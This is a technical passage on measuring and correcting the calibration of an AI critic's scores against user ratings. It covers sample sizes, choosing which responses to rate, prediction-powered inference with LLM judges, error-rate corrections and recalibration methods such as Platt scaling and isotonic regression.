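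Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that fixed rules can be badly wrong for a particular model. They simulated outcomes for a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assuming its predictions were exactly right, and drew calibration curves for 100 samples of 100 patients each. The curves showed observed risks from 0 to about 30% where the predicted risk was below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% where it was 90%. A team that drew one such curve from 100 ratings could easily mistake chance variation for miscalibration.

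They recommend calculating the sample size from the expected scores and the desired precision. For the covid model, where 43% of patients deteriorated, estimating the overall risk to within about five percentage points required 423 patients, and estimating the slope to within ±0.15 required 949. With 949 patients, the simulated curves varied by about 5 to 15 points over most of the range. More than doubling the sample to 2,137 narrowed this only to 5 to 10 points, so they considered the larger sample hard to justify.

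Estimating the slope takes more ratings when the scores are close together. If a calibrated critic gives half of the responses 0.8 and half 0.4, a margin of ±0.15 on the slope takes about 1,100 ratings. With scores of 0.7 and 0.5, it takes about 4,200. A critic that can barely separate good responses from bad ones is therefore hard to check for overconfidence, although overconfidence can't make its scores as wrong.

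Riley and colleagues' standards are for measuring calibration precisely, but a team can detect a large error with far fewer ratings. The table below shows what a team can establish with different numbers of ratings. The first two rows assume scores near 0.7 and 80% power, the slope row assumes scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the rankECE rows assume scores near 0.5. The last row comes from the covid simulations, which used samples of 233 to 466 patients for the third column and 949 for the fourth.

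| What the ratings can establish | 30 ratings | 100 ratings | 300 ratings | 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error in the average score that the mean check detects | 23 points | 13 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| Smallest tolerance within which an equivalence test confirms a correct average | 24 points | 13 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 95% margin of error for the slope | ±0.9 | ±0.5 | ±0.3 | ±0.16 |
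| Typical gap at which the large-sample rankECE test rejects | 27 points | 20 points | 15 points | 11 points |
| Typical gap at which the finite-sample rankECE test rejects | never rejects | 35 points | 25 points | 18 points |
| Spread of calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model (Riley and colleagues) | – | 30 to 40 points | 15 to 25 points | 5 to 15 points |

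## Choosing which responses to rate and using unrated ones

The sample sizes in the last section mostly assume that a team rates a random sample of its responses. A team can often use fewer ratings, because it has far more responses than ratings and the critic has already scored all of them. It can choose which responses to send to raters and have an automated judge rate the others.

### Choosing responses by score

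Suppose 2% of a product's responses score near 0.9 and the team can collect 200 ratings. A random sample would include about four of these responses. If users approve 90% of them, the share of positive ratings among four has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/4) = 0.15, which is too large to tell 0.9 from 0.7. If the team instead uses 50 of the 200 ratings on these responses, the standard error falls to √(0.9 × 0.1/50) ≈ 0.04.

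Choosing by score doesn't distort the calibration curve, because the curve gives the approval rate separately for each score. Rating more responses at 0.9 makes that point on the curve more precise without moving it. If the chance of selection depends only on the score, then

P(Y = 1 | s, selected) = P(Y = 1 | s).

Choosing responses by their rating does distort the curve, for the same reason that oversampling distorts a critic's scores. If a team builds a balanced test set from 100 of its 800 thumbs-up responses and 100 of its 200 thumbs-down responses, the odds of a positive rating fall to a quarter of their original value at every score. Only half of the selected responses with a calibrated score of 0.8 would have a positive rating, and the critic would look 30 points overconfident unless the team applied the oversampling formula.

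Choosing by the content of the prompt can also bias the calibration check. In an earlier example, a calibrated score of 0.8 covered two kinds of request, one where everyone approved and one where 60% did. A team that rated only the second kind, perhaps because it looked harder, would wrongly conclude that a score of 0.8 corresponds to 60% approval. Letting users ignore a request for a rating can also bias the check, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may respond at different rates. Choosing by score works as described only if the team picks at random among responses with similar scores and most of the people it asks reply.

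Overall averages need weights because the sample no longer has the same mix of responses as the product's traffic. Suppose users approve half of the responses in the other 98% of traffic. The team would see about 45 approvals in its 50 high-scoring responses and 75 in the other 150, or 60% overall. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives the correct figure, 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 50.8%. The gaps in an ECE estimate need the same weights. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of such a weighted average as the sum of each group's variance multiplied by its squared weight.

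The best way to divide the ratings among groups depends on what the team wants to know. To estimate the overall approval rate, the team should give each group a number of ratings proportional to p√(θ(1 − θ)), where p is the group's share of traffic and θ is its approval rate. If the team wants good estimates for every group, with more weight on common ones, the number should be proportional to √(pθ(1 − θ)), as *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) shows. The approval rates are unknown in advance, but the scores are a reasonable first guess.

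| How the team divides 200 ratings | Ratings near 0.9 | Standard error near 0.9 | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the overall rate | 2 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| At random | 4 | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| Ji and colleagues' rule | 16 | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| 50 set aside | 50 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Setting aside 50 ratings makes the estimate for scores near 0.9 more than three times as precise and the overall estimate only slightly worse. This is worthwhile for a product that shows only high-scoring responses.

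### Letting earlier ratings guide the choice

A team that collects ratings one at a time can use the early ones to decide where to look next. Ji and colleagues do this with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among uncertain options:

1. For each group of responses, keep a probability distribution over its approval rate.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Treat the drawn values as true, and pick the group where the next rating would be most useful. If the aim is to find the worst-calibrated group, pick the one with the largest calibration error under the drawn values.
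4. Rate a random response from that group, update its distribution, and repeat.

Groups with few ratings have wide distributions, so the method sometimes draws extreme values for them and selects another of their responses to rate. In tests on image and text classifiers, the method needed significantly fewer labels than choosing at random. It chooses at random within a group, so it doesn't favour approved or disapproved responses there.

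Other methods choose individual responses, with a higher probability for those likely to be informative, and then correct for the uneven selection. *CELEUS*, whose e-value intervals came up earlier, is a method of this kind. Before collecting any ratings, *CELEUS* assigns each of the N responses in a pool a predicted rating Ŷ from a cheaper source. Each time it obtains a real rating Y, it calculates

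(sum of ratings known so far + sum of predictions for the rest)/N + (Y − Ŷ)/(N·q),

where q is the probability with which it chose that response. Suppose the pool has 1,000 responses and the first one chosen had a probability of 1/200, five times the probability under random choice. Its predicted rating was 0.9, but the user disapproved, so the prediction was 0.9 too high. The last term lowers the estimate by 0.9/(1,000/200) = 0.18. With random choice it would have been lowered by 0.9. A response that is five times as likely to be chosen counts one fifth as much, so on average the last term equals the average error of the predictions:

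Σ q_i · (Y_i − Ŷ_i)/(N·q_i) = Σ (Y_i − Ŷ_i)/N.

One such correction is very noisy, so *CELEUS* combines the results from many ratings. It also sets a minimum for q, since a response chosen with a tiny probability would get an enormous weight. On language-model benchmarks, it needed 54 to 62% fewer evaluated examples than rival methods to reach the same precision. The benchmarks measured average performance, so estimating a critic's overall approval rate might require fewer ratings by a similar margin, but the result provides little evidence about estimating the full calibration curve.

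Active selection can also be used to train a classifier. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, estimate the calibration error of each unlabelled example from the labels of examples with similar scores. They label the examples with the highest estimated error, retrain, and repeat. On six image datasets, their classifiers had lower calibration error than classifiers trained with other selection rules. They point out that choosing examples by input doesn't change the probability of a label given the input, but the calibration curve averages over all responses with the same score, and retraining changes which responses those are. Ratings chosen using the old critic's scores are therefore not a random sample of the responses that get each score from the new critic. A team that retrains this way should keep a separate random sample for checking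 calibration.

### Starting from the critic's own score

With few ratings in a score range, the observed share of approvals varies a lot by chance. A Bayesian estimate steadies it by combining the ratings with a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what the team believed beforehand. For an approval rate, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, because it acts like a set of imaginary ratings. If the critic's average score in the range is s and the prior is worth m ratings, the prior is Beta(ms, m(1 − s)), and after r approvals in n real ratings the distribution becomes

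Beta(ms + r, m(1 − s) + n − r), with mean (ms + r)/(m + n).

Suppose the score is 0.9 and the prior is worth ten ratings, nine imaginary approvals and one imaginary disapproval. The team then collects 20 ratings and gets 14 approvals. The estimated approval rate is (9 + 14)/(10 + 20) = 0.77, between the observed 0.70 and the score of 0.90. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the approval rate is between about 0.60 and 0.90. This range is called the 95% credible interval.

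The prior in this example trusts the critic, and that can hide the miscalibration the team is looking for. Rearranging the formula gives

estimate − s = (n/(n + m)) × (observed share − s),

so the prior shrinks every observed gap by the same fraction, whether the gap is real or due to chance. Here the gap falls from 20 points to 13. Yet if the true rate were 0.9, there would be only a 1% chance of 14 or fewer approvals in 20, so the ratings alone are strong evidence of a problem.

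| Prior centred on 0.9, worth | Estimate after 14 approvals in 20 | Apparent gap from the score |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.70 | 20 points |
| 2 ratings | 0.72 | 18 points |
| 10 ratings | 0.77 | 13 points |
| 100 ratings | 0.87 | 3 points |

Ji and colleagues use a prior worth two ratings, which does little harm. They estimate the ECE by repeatedly drawing an approval rate for each bin from its beta distribution and calculating the ECE from the draws. This can make the critic look worse than it is. Before any ratings arrive, their prior for a bin with a score of 0.5 spreads the approval rate evenly from 0 to 1, so the drawn rates are 0.25 away from the score on average. The mean of the same distribution is 0.5, so using the mean instead would suggest perfect calibration. With few ratings, both estimates mostly reflect the prior.

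A strong prior is reasonable if it comes from evidence such as hundreds of ratings of an earlier version of the same critic, but not if it comes from the critic's own confidence. A team that wants steadier estimates should test calibration on the raw ratings before applying the prior.

### Letting an automated judge rate the rest

A language model that judges whether a response is good can rate thousands of responses for little money. Its verdicts differ from those of users, but a small set of human ratings can show by how much. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. For an approval rate, the estimate is

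average verdict on N unrated responses + average of (human rating − verdict) on n rated responses.

Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 unrated responses. On 100 randomly chosen responses that people also rated, it approves 78 and people approve 66. The judge's approval rate is 12 points too high, so the estimate of people's approval rate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey statistics in the 1970s and research on missing data in the 1990s. A terrible judge makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average because the second term removes any bias in the first.

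It can even make the estimate noisier than using the human ratings alone. If verdicts and ratings have the same variance and a correlation of 0.4, the differences between them vary 1.2 times as much as the ratings do, so 100 ratings do the work of 83. A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by using

average human rating + λ × (average verdict on unrated − average verdict on rated),

where λ is close to zero for a judge whose verdicts are uninformative. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance at the best λ:

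(variance of one human rating/n) × (1 − ρ² · N/(n + N)),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human ratings. When N is much larger than n, the last factor is 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7 that is 0.51, so 100 ratings do the work of 100/0.51 ≈ 196.

| Correlation between judge and people | What 100 ratings are worth with 400 unrated responses | What they are worth with ample unrated responses |
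|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 108 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 164 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 284 | 526 |

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which 65 human ratings with 2,000 automated ones are as good as 100 human ratings with 400 automated ones. By the formula above, the correlation between the automated and human ratings would have to be about 0.85.

A correlation of 0.7 is high for individual users' ratings, because even a perfect judge can't predict which of several users will disapprove of a response. If half of all responses have an approval probability of 85% and the other half 15%, a judge that scored each response with its exact probability would have a correlation of 0.7 with the ratings. The critic can serve as the judge for estimating the overall approval rate, but the gain may be small. In the first worked example, with calibrated scores of 0.8 and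 0.4, the correlation between score and rating is 0.41, so 100 ratings combined with the scores give an estimate as precise as 120 ratings alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) shows that when a team compares two versions of a chatbot on the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the judge's verdicts and the difference in human ratings. A judge that is good at telling easy prompts from hard ones may not help choose between two answers to the same prompt.

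Checking calibration is harder for a similar reason. To estimate the approval rate among responses scored near 0.9, a team can apply PPI to those responses alone. But it can't use the critic as the judge, because scores within a narrow range hardly vary and so barely correlate with the ratings. It needs a judge with information that the critic lacks. If that judge had a correlation of 0.5 within the range, the standard error from 50 ratings would fall from 0.042 to 0.037, a modest gain for the extra work.

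Grouping the responses and choosing how many to rate in each group can reduce the error further. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the responses into groups in advance, applies PPI++ to each with its own λ, and weights the results by each group's share of traffic. The method can also collect more ratings in groups where the judge's confidence suggests the judge is less reliable. The confidence intervals are valid in large samples even if the judge's confidence is miscalibrated, because it affects only how many ratings each group gets. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also groups responses by the judge's confidence, and tries both a proportional split of the ratings and one guided by uncertainty.

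The other refinement is for judges that output a score instead of a verdict. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) uses the rated sample to recalibrate the judge's scores before combining them with the ratings. In large samples, a straight-line correction gives nearly the same result as PPI++, and a flexible rising curve is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other correction that keeps the order of the scores. With 100 ratings, however, the curve may follow chance variation.

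### Correcting a judge's error rates

A different correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, works from the judge's error rates. Let the sensitivity q₁ be the share of approved responses that the judge also approves, and the specificity q₀ the share of disapproved responses that it also disapproves. If the true approval rate is θ, the judge approves a share

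p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of all responses. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If this judge approves 66% of responses, the true rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 60%. Without this correction, the judge overstates any true approval rate below 75% and understates any rate above it.

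The team estimates the two error rates from responses that both people and the judge have rated. It may choose these responses by their human rating, because sensitivity describes only the approved responses and specificity only the disapproved ones. After a pilot of about ten responses of each kind, Lee and colleagues collect more ratings of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. The team must not choose responses by the judge's verdict, since that changes both error rates. The rule is reversed for the calibration curve, where the team can safely choose by score but not by human rating.

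The error-rate correction could therefore help with ratings that users volunteer. In an earlier example, 600 of 1,000 users were satisfied, but only 12 of them and 24 dissatisfied users left a rating. Lee and colleagues' judge would approve 66% of all the responses and, on average, 18 of the 36 rated ones. Plain PPI would estimate an approval rate of 0.66 + (12 − 18)/36 = 49%. That is much closer to the true 60% than the 33% approval rate among rated responses, but it is still wrong because PPI needs the rated responses to be a random sample. The error-rate correction gives exactly 60% if the estimated error rates are right.

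This works only if the judge recognises satisfied users equally well whether or not they leave a rating, and likewise for dissatisfied users. Users who press thumbs-down may have received obviously bad answers, in which case the judge's specificity would be higher on rated responses than on unrated ones. Even if the assumption holds, 36 ratings leave a margin of error of about 21 points.

With a random sample, the error-rate correction can be less precise than using the human ratings alone. Suppose people rate 200 random responses, the true approval rate is 60%, and the judge rates an unlimited number of others. The 95% margin of error is 6.8 points with the human ratings alone, 8.6 points with the error-rate correction, and 5.3 points with PPI++. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which their correction has a smaller variance than the human ratings alone. If a judge is equally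 accurate on approved and disapproved responses, it must be right at least 85% of the time, and more often if the approval rate is far from 50%. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

### When the corrections become unstable

The denominator of the error-rate formula, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the judge separates good responses from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The formula divides any error in p by J, so an error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points at J = 0.6 and 10 points at J = 0.1. PPI++ is safer because λ approaches zero as J does, so the estimate comes to rely on the human ratings.

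Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the danger is greatest when a team measures the judge's error rates on one model and uses them to correct its verdicts on another. This reduces the ratings needed, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, using two larger models as judges. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the estimates corrected with shared error rates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

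Using separate ratings for each model helped only partly. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 13 to 15 points, but most of its intervals missed the true difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J was at least 0.40 for both. PPI++ correctly found almost no difference there, while the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 and 6 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval for each model, and trusting a shared correction less when J differs more between the models.

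Fiedler's warning and Lee and colleagues' recommendation rest on different assumptions. The error-rate correction still works when the approval rate changes, if the judge's error rates stay the same, while PPI++ allows any pattern of errors but needs human ratings of a random sample of the responses in question. Checking whether the error rates stay the same requires people to rate responses from both models, which uses up much of the saving in ratings.

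Similar problems can arise between score ranges of a single critic. Disapproved responses with high critic scores often look good but aren't, so the judge may wrongly approve them too. Suppose users approve only 70% of responses scored 0.9. The judge still approves 90% of the responses users approve, but its specificity in this range is 0.3 instead of the usual 0.7. It then approves 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84% of these responses. Correcting that with the overall error rates gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 90%, so the critic looks perfectly calibrated in this range even though its scores are 20 points too high. User ratings of responses in this range would reveal the error.

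### Calibration without ground truth

Some methods try to do without human ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a statistical model that can estimate a judge's errors from its repeated verdicts on the same items. Repeated verdicts show how consistent a judge is, but it may make the same mistake each time. In simulations with a weak judge (J = 0.20), the model without human labels overestimated the share of positive items by 21 points. When the judge was wrong more often than right, the error was 30 points. Labelling 10% of the items made the estimates approximately unbiased in both cases, and PPI's estimates were also approximately unbiased.

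Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, instead assume that a less accurate but better-calibrated reference model is available, and look for contradictions between its predictions and the main model's. In their example, the main model predicts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model predicts 50% for every case and is calibrated, so the true average is 50% and the main model isn't calibrated. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which under the Brier score is to raise the two predictions to 20% and 80%.

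Kong and colleagues prove that this lowers the expected loss whatever the true rates are, if the reference is calibrated. In the example, the Brier score falls by 0.01. They also prove that no adjustment can guarantee an improvement when the two models' predictions are compatible, meaning both could be calibrated at once. But a lower loss doesn't always mean a smaller calibration error. If the true rate were 50% in both halves, the original predictions would be off by 40 and 20 points and the adjusted ones by 30 and 30, so the ECE would be 0.30 before and after.

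The tests used multiple-choice questions and three families of 8-billion-parameter language models. The main model was the version trained to follow instructions, which tends to be overconfident, and the reference was the base version. The table shows the results on one benchmark, alongside those of a one-parameter correction that used 1,531 questions with known answers.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after, no labels | ECE after, 1,531 labels |
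|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

For two of the three models, the label-free method did slightly better than the correction that uses labels. For Llama, it removed only about half of the error, and Kong and colleagues attribute this to a less informative reference.

The right reference for a critic of user approval is less clear. Base language models are often calibrated about the answers to questions, but they aren't trained to match the approval rate in a particular product. An older critic that passed a calibration check is a better candidate, if users and responses haven't changed much since. The live approval rate is another, because a constant prediction equal to the base rate is always calibrated. It can be used to correct the average score, but not to identify which scores are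 too high.

A team that doesn't know which of two models is better calibrated needs labels to find out. To estimate how many, Kong and colleagues drew samples of different sizes and recorded the smallest size at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of samples. The average was between 48 and 197 labels in eight of their nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 750 in the ninth because the two ECEs were only 0.03 apart. They used ordinary binned ECE, whose upward bias is larger for the better-calibrated model, so a debiased estimate would probably need fewer labels. But a team that has collected 50 to 200 ratings to choose a reference could use them to correct the critic directly.

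## Correcting the score with about a hundred ratings

Recalibration passes the critic's scores through a function that the team fits to rated responses, and leaves the critic itself unchanged. If users approve 80% of the responses that the critic scores at 0.9, the function should turn 0.9 into 0.8. A simple function can correct only certain kinds of error, while a flexible one can correct almost any but also fits chance variation in the ratings, which is large with only a hundred of them.

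### Adjusting the log-odds

Suppose a team has 20 ratings at each of five scores. The scores average 0.59, but users approved only 48 of the 100 responses. Four recalibration methods give these corrected scores:

| Score | Approved, out of 20 | Shift | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 (25%) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 6 (30%) | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
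| 0.60 | 11 (55%) | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.80 | 10 (50%) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.525 |
| 0.95 | 16 (80%) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

As before, t stands for the log-odds of a score, ln(s/(1 − s)), and σ for the sigmoid function. The simplest correction is a single shift, σ(t + a). The best a, which is −0.65 in the example, makes the corrected scores add up to the number of approvals. This is the same formula as for oversampling, but the team estimates the shift from ratings instead of calculating it from base rates. It works well if the critic's only error is in the base rate. A shift can't correct overconfidence, so in the example it lowers the top score only to 0.91, although users approved 80% of the responses that received that score.

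Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a temperature T, giving σ(t/T). Scores move towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. The best value here is 2.18, which corrects the overconfidence but leaves the average at 0.56, because a score of 0.5 doesn't move. The method can badly distort scores for rare events. Turning a P[Love] score of 0.0221 into the live rate of 0.001 would require a T of about 0.55, which would also raise a score of 0.9 to 0.98. The oversampling formula instead reduces 0.9 to 0.075.

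*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling failed on models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Class weights had distorted the scores, and isotonic regression, a more flexible method, worked best for four of the five models. The paper attributes the failure to the scores' tendency to cluster at both ends of the scale. The class weights may also have contributed more simply, by adding a constant to the log-odds that temperature scaling can't subtract.

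Platt scaling combines both adjustments in σ(a + b·t), with two free parameters. It fits the same line as Cox's intercept-and-slope check but uses the line to change the scores. The best a and b satisfy two equations:

Σ(Y_i − p_i) = 0 and Σ(Y_i − p_i)·t_i = 0,

where p_i is the corrected score. In other words, the corrected scores must have the same total as the ratings, and the same total when each response is weighted by its log-odds. The five scores have log-odds of −1.39, −0.41, 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. For the ratings, the two totals are 48 and 56.1. The uncorrected scores give 59 and 74.2, so both are too high. A computer starts from a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, and adjusts the two numbers until the totals match. It arrives at a = −0.41 and b = 0.55. A score of 0.95 then becomes σ(−0.41 + 0.55 × 2.94) = 0.77.

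The corrected score of 0.77 is only a rough estimate. The slope has a standard error of about 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected score runs from 0.59 to 0.89. The original score of 0.95 was therefore fairly clearly too high, but we can't tell precisely by how much from these ratings.

Platt scaling can also fail when the scores separate approved from disapproved responses almost perfectly in a small sample. A steeper slope then always fits better, so the fit never settles on a value. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) saw a slope reach 79,820 before they limited the size of each adjustment. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes a fit that keeps the slope between 0 and 50. Platt's own remedy was to replace the ratings of 1 and 0 with targets slightly inside that range. With 48 approvals and 52 disapprovals,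 the targets would be 49/50 and 1/54.

Beta calibration adds a third parameter:

σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c).

If a = b, this is Platt scaling. If they differ, the function can adjust low and high scores by different amounts. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01 while a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91. A team might need this for a critic whose low scores are reliable but whose high scores are too high.

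### Following the ratings more closely

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of positive ratings in its bin. It has one free parameter per bin and doesn't assume that the correction is a smooth curve. With one bin for each score in the example, 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.8 becomes 0.50. This reverses the order of the two groups because of a single approval.

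Isotonic regression prevents reversals by fitting the best function that never falls. The usual algorithm starts with the observed shares in order of score. Whenever a share is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and uses their combined share. Here it merges 11/20 and 10/20 into 21/40, or 0.525. The corrected scores no longer distinguish these groups, so a team that also ranks responses should keep the original scores for ranking.

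The number of steps depends on the data, and the lowest and highest steps are often extreme. For the eight rated responses used earlier to illustrate binned ECE, isotonic regression gives the lowest score a probability of 0, the next five a probability of 0.2, and the top two a probability of 1. Two thumbs-up ratings are too few to justify certainty of approval. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, with 25 examples, every corrected score was exactly 0 or 1. They suggest limiting the output to between 0.02 and 0.98.

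Venn-Abers prediction handles this problem by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new response. One fit adds the response to the data with a rating of 0 and gives a probability p₀, and the other adds it with a rating of 1 and gives p₁. If new responses come from the same population as the rated ones, the probability from the fit that used the user's actual rating is calibrated, whatever the sample size. The team doesn't know in advance which one that is, but a wider gap between the two means the correction is more uncertain. A common way to combine them into a single score is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). If a ninth response scores 0.95 in the example with eight ratings, p₀ is 2/3 and p₁ is 1, so the combined score is 0.75.

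### Results with 50, 100 and 1,000 ratings

Every fitted correction adds some error of its own, because a different sample of ratings would have produced a different function. If the function has k free parameters, the typical size of this chance error is roughly

√(k·v/n),

where n is the number of ratings and v is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single rating. The table assumes approval rates near 0.7, so v is 0.21.

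| Method | Function fitted | Free parameters | Chance error, 50 ratings | 100 ratings | 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | σ(t + a) | 1 | 6 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Temperature scaling | σ(t/T) | 1 | 6 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Platt scaling | σ(a + b·t) | 2 | 9 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| Beta calibration | σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c) | 3 | 11 points | 8 points | 3 points |
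| Histogram binning | share positive in each of ten bins | 10 | 20 points | 14 points | 5 points |
| Isotonic regression | rising steps | set by the data | 14 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| Venn-Abers | two sets of rising steps | set by the data | similar to isotonic | similar to isotonic | similar to isotonic |

The isotonic figures apply when the approval rate is the same at every score. With n ratings, the method then behaves as if it had 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n parameters, which is about 5.2 for 100 ratings. The chance error is similar in size when the approval rate rises steadily with the score.

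A correction helps on average only if it removes more error than it adds. With 100 ratings, Platt scaling will therefore probably help little if the critic's scores are already typically within six points of the truth. With 50 ratings, the same applies to scores within about nine points. A penalty that pulls a towards 0 and b towards 1 reduces the chance error, but it undercorrects a critic that is far off. At 1,000 ratings, the chance error of every method in the table is at most about five points, and the shape of the function starts to matter more than its number of parameters.

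Khan and Misri found roughly this order when they corrected Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. They split 1,065 questions into four groups by question type and number of options, and measured how many labelled questions per group each method needed to cut the average ECE by at least 35%. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more labels per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and with up to 320 it reached an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. A language model wrote both the questions and the labels, so the exact numbers may not apply to user ratings, which are noisier.

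Using one correction for everything can make calibration worse. In the same experiments, Laya was overconfident on questions with many options and underconfident on questions with few. A single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039. A critic could have the same problem if it scores coding answers too high and casual chat too low. Separate Platt fits would leave a team with only 50 ratings for each kind of request. A compromise is to fit a shared slope and a separate intercept for each kind, which takes three parameters instead of four.

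*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also favours smooth functions. It covers nearly 2,000 experiments on image classifiers and models for tabular data, more than 1,100 of them with two outcomes. Averaged over the three collections of two-outcome experiments, the best methods were Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration, and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt's line. In the largest collection, Platt scaling on the raw scores and binning both made predictions worse. Even the best methods in that collection were only slightly better than leaving the scores alone, presumably because many of the models needed little correction.

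*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends collecting 50 to 200 labels and refitting the temperature, and cites a finding that 50 labels can restore most of a model's calibration after conditions change. That finding is plausible for a model whose error is large and simple, but it can't be a general rule, because with 50 ratings the chance error alone is six to nine points.

### Sharing the ratings between fitting and checking

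A team can't judge a correction on the ratings used to fit it. Platt scaling makes the corrected scores add up to the number of approvals, so the mean check on those ratings always gives z = 0. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that isotonic regression does the same. In Khan and Misri's tests, isotonic regression had an average ECE of 0.000 on the data used to fit it and 0.108 on other data. The two figures were 0.035 and 0.078 for Platt scaling, and almost equal for temperature scaling.

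The log loss of a correction with k parameters is about k/n nats lower on the n ratings used to fit it than on new ones. With 100 ratings, that difference is 0.02 for Platt scaling and 0.10 for ten bins. In the worked example, the Platt fit lowers the log loss from 0.690 to 0.619 on the ratings used to fit it, a gain of 0.071. The gain on new ratings would probably be closer to 0.05.

Setting aside half of the ratings for checking would solve the problem, but it would leave only 50 for the fit. Cross-fitting uses every rating for both purposes:

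1. Divide the 100 ratings at random into five folds of 20.
2. Fit the correction on four folds, and apply it to the fifth.
3. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one once. Every response now has a corrected score from a function that never used its rating.
4. Compare the log loss or Brier score of these 100 corrected scores with that of the original scores.
5. If the correction helps, fit it again on all 100 ratings and use that version in the product.

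The check evaluates functions fitted on 80 ratings, so it slightly understates the quality of the final function. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes the same procedure for language models that grade medical diagnoses. The researchers tested isotonic corrections with five-fold cross-validation, then refitted them on all 330 scores from human experts.

Ratings from the same user or conversation should go in the same fold. Otherwise the correction is tested on responses very similar to those it was fitted on. Khan and Misri found that temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073 with random folds, but only to 0.099 when they held out a whole set of questions at a time. The 0.099 figure is probably a better guide to performance on new data.

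Cross-fitting removes the bias but not the noise. In the worked example, the estimated gain in log loss has a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the gain. With so few ratings, how they are divided into folds can also change which method looks best. On Khan and Misri's first division, histogram binning had the lowest ECE of the four methods and isotonic regression the highest. Averaged over ten divisions, those two had about the same ECE, and Platt scaling's was clearly lower. A team with 100 ratings would do better to choose a simple method in advance than to try all seven and keep the one that scores best.

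### Guarantees with unlimited data

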